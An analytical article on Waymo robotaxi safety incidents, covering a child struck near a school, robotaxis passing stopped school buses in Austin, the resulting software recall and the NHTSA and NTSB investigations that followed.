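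Waymo says the car had braked to under 6 mph by the time it hit the child. In a blog post quoted in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, the company claimed that a "fully attentive human driver in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph.

The 14 mph figure comes from Waymo's model of an ideal driver, who is unimpaired and always watching the developing conflict. The model estimates the impact speed from when such a driver would react and how they would brake. If driver and car both brake at 7 m/s², the difference between 14 and 6 mph means the driver starts braking about 0.3 seconds later than the car, which is a believable advantage for a computer. Few real drivers are as attentive as the modelled one, so the comparison is a demanding test of the car's reactions.

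However, "this same situation" presumably includes driving at 17 mph past a queue of cars outside a school. Waymo's comparison takes that speed as given and covers only who would have braked sooner, so it doesn't show whether the speed was right. NHTSA is examining that earlier choice of speed as part of its investigation into whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" given the nearby school, the drop-off time and the young pedestrians. It also plans to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones, including whether they keep to posted limits.

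A rough calculation shows how different the answers can be. Suppose the Waymo took half a second to start braking. Its reported speeds then imply that the child was about 7.4 metres away when she came into view, close to the distance in the earlier stopping-distance example. With the same distance, braking and reaction times, other approach speeds give these results:

| Driver | Approach speed | Impact speed |
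|---|---|---|
| Waymo's car | 17 mph | 6 mph |
| Waymo's car | 15 mph | none |
| Attentive human | 17 mph | 14 mph |
| Attentive human | 15 mph | 9 mph |
| Attentive human | 13 mph | none |

The human driver in the comparison, who does worse than the Waymo at 17 mph, would have stopped in time at 13 mph. Driving at 13 mph instead of 17 adds about four seconds per hundred metres, and the Waymo had no passenger to delay. The Waymo would have stopped in time at 15 mph, the speed limit in the zone it had left less than two seconds earlier.

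These results depend on Waymo's figure for the impact speed, which the NTSB's preliminary account doesn't include. They may also understate the benefit of slowing down. The child came from the car's left and had crossed nearly the car's full width when it hit her, so a car that arrived slightly later might have missed her.

A rule that lets the car speed up at the end of a slow zone, whatever is happening in the street, could have put movement ahead of pedestrians here. Neither agency has published evidence that Waymo's planner follows such a rule. The car was 8 mph under its limit when it encountered the child. The planner may have been limiting its speed in case pedestrians were hidden from view, or the car may just have been still gathering speed after the corner. The planner's record of its target speed would show which explanation is right, but it isn't public.

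Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymo's cars obey the speed limit, unlike many people driving through school zones, and that a faster car would have hurt the child much more. He is probably right, and his point supports replacing typical drivers with Waymo's cars. But it doesn't address NHTSA's concern, because a car can go slower than most drivers would and still be going too fast for a particular street.

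The NTSB's account was still preliminary in September 2026 and gave no probable cause. News reports from November mention NHTSA's investigation of the collision but give no outcome.

### Austin, 2025: moving on to let the bus through

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for one and then drove round it. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car came from a side street, passed in front of the bus near students who were getting off, and continued along its other side. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. It thought similar incidents had probably happened already, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

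Many of the incidents were in Austin, Texas, where the school district had documented 19 by late November. In one, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing the street. The head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had a software fix and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form it filed on 10 December to recall 3,067 cars. Waymo designs its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. This feature predated the problem, which Waymo traced to a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that release, a car waiting for a stopped school bus sometimes registered itself as blocking the bus, and could then drive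 on to clear the road.

In this case, the record supports the charge that the software put a rule about traffic flow ahead of pedestrians. Waymo describes the remedy as software that does not "prioritize moving to avoid impeding vehicles" over staying stopped for a school bus. However, the vehicle it moved to avoid impeding was the bus itself, and Waymo doesn't mention the passenger's progress in its explanation.

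The wrong ranking could go unnoticed because the order of two rules matters only when both apply. Waymo's cars had the rule about priority vehicles before August, but it rarely or never conflicted with waiting for a school bus until the new prediction method made the cars register a conflict. Writing the priorities down, as Censi and colleagues do in their rulebooks, would make their order easier to inspect, but developers would still need to test it again after each change to prediction, even if the priorities hadn't changed.

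Waymo sent the fix to its cars between 5 and 17 November. It linked 12 traffic citations to the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions. It also noted that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. This ability reduces the danger, but a bus can hide a child until it is too late for the car to stop.

The school district doubted the fix from the start. Its lawyer, quoted by Government Technology, complained that five of the 19 violations had happened after Waymo's letter of 5 November, which said that updates were in place. The last cars did not receive the update until 17 November, so some or all of those five may have involved cars without it. The district had also asked Waymo to stop operating while students were travelling to and from school. That would have protected them from any remaining software fault, but it would also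 have prevented every trip in those hours. Waymo refused and considered its fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

### After the recall

The violations continued, and by late January 2026 the Austin district had documented 23, some of them after the recall (Education Week, 2026). The NTSB opened its own investigation, and its preliminary account of one incident suggests that the recall may have fixed one cause but not others.

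On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students. Three human drivers then passed the bus in another lane. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth driver passed the bus. The assistant incorrectly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A human driver behind it did the same.

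The car waited until a person told it, incorrectly, that it could go, and nothing in this account suggests that it moved to avoid blocking the bus. The software might have waited anyway if it had treated a possible school bus as a real one until the stop arms folded away. That would delay a passenger whenever the car mistook another vehicle for a school bus, but usually by no more than the length of a stop.

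Five of the six vehicles that passed the stopped school bus had human drivers, so the fault isn't unique to robotaxis. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers do this before deciding on the recall. The district's count of violations, like the crossing guards' close calls, doesn't show whether robotaxis or human drivers do it more often. Riggs, who looked into the Austin cases, told KQED that people were reporting different situations as if they were the same, and that Waymo wasn't entirely to blame in all of them. The January incident supports his first point. He also expected a software patch to stop the fleet from repeating an error, but a patch prevents only errors with the cause it addresses.

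In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters reported that most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after the date Waymo said the fix was complete (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, The Straits Times, 2026). The agency wants to establish whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, but it hasn't found that the fix failed.

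Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" to how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* adds that Waymo promised to answer NHTSA's questions. Waymo also said it favoured more discussion of how recalls should work for software that developers keep updating.

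Both statements can be true. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, but there have been roughly nine months of school since. If Waymo's cars illegally passed 10 buses a month before the fix and 3 a month afterwards, there would be 20 incidents before it and 27 after, even though the monthly rate had fallen by 70%. Growth in miles driven would further increase the share that came after the fix.

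Waymo's reply raises the possibility that the November update only partly fixed the problem. If the incidents stopped in March along with the citations, all the incidents after the update happened within about four months. For those months to have had more incidents than the two months before the update, the monthly rate must have stayed above half its earlier level. Something Waymo changed in the spring would then have stopped the remaining incidents. But a citation requires a camera or a witness and a decision to issue a ticket, so incidents may also have continued without citations.

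NHTSA could use monthly counts of incidents and of encounters with stopped school buses to distinguish between these possibilities. The public can't do this because the agency has kept the total confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a summary of the filing on the website Bot Mutiny.
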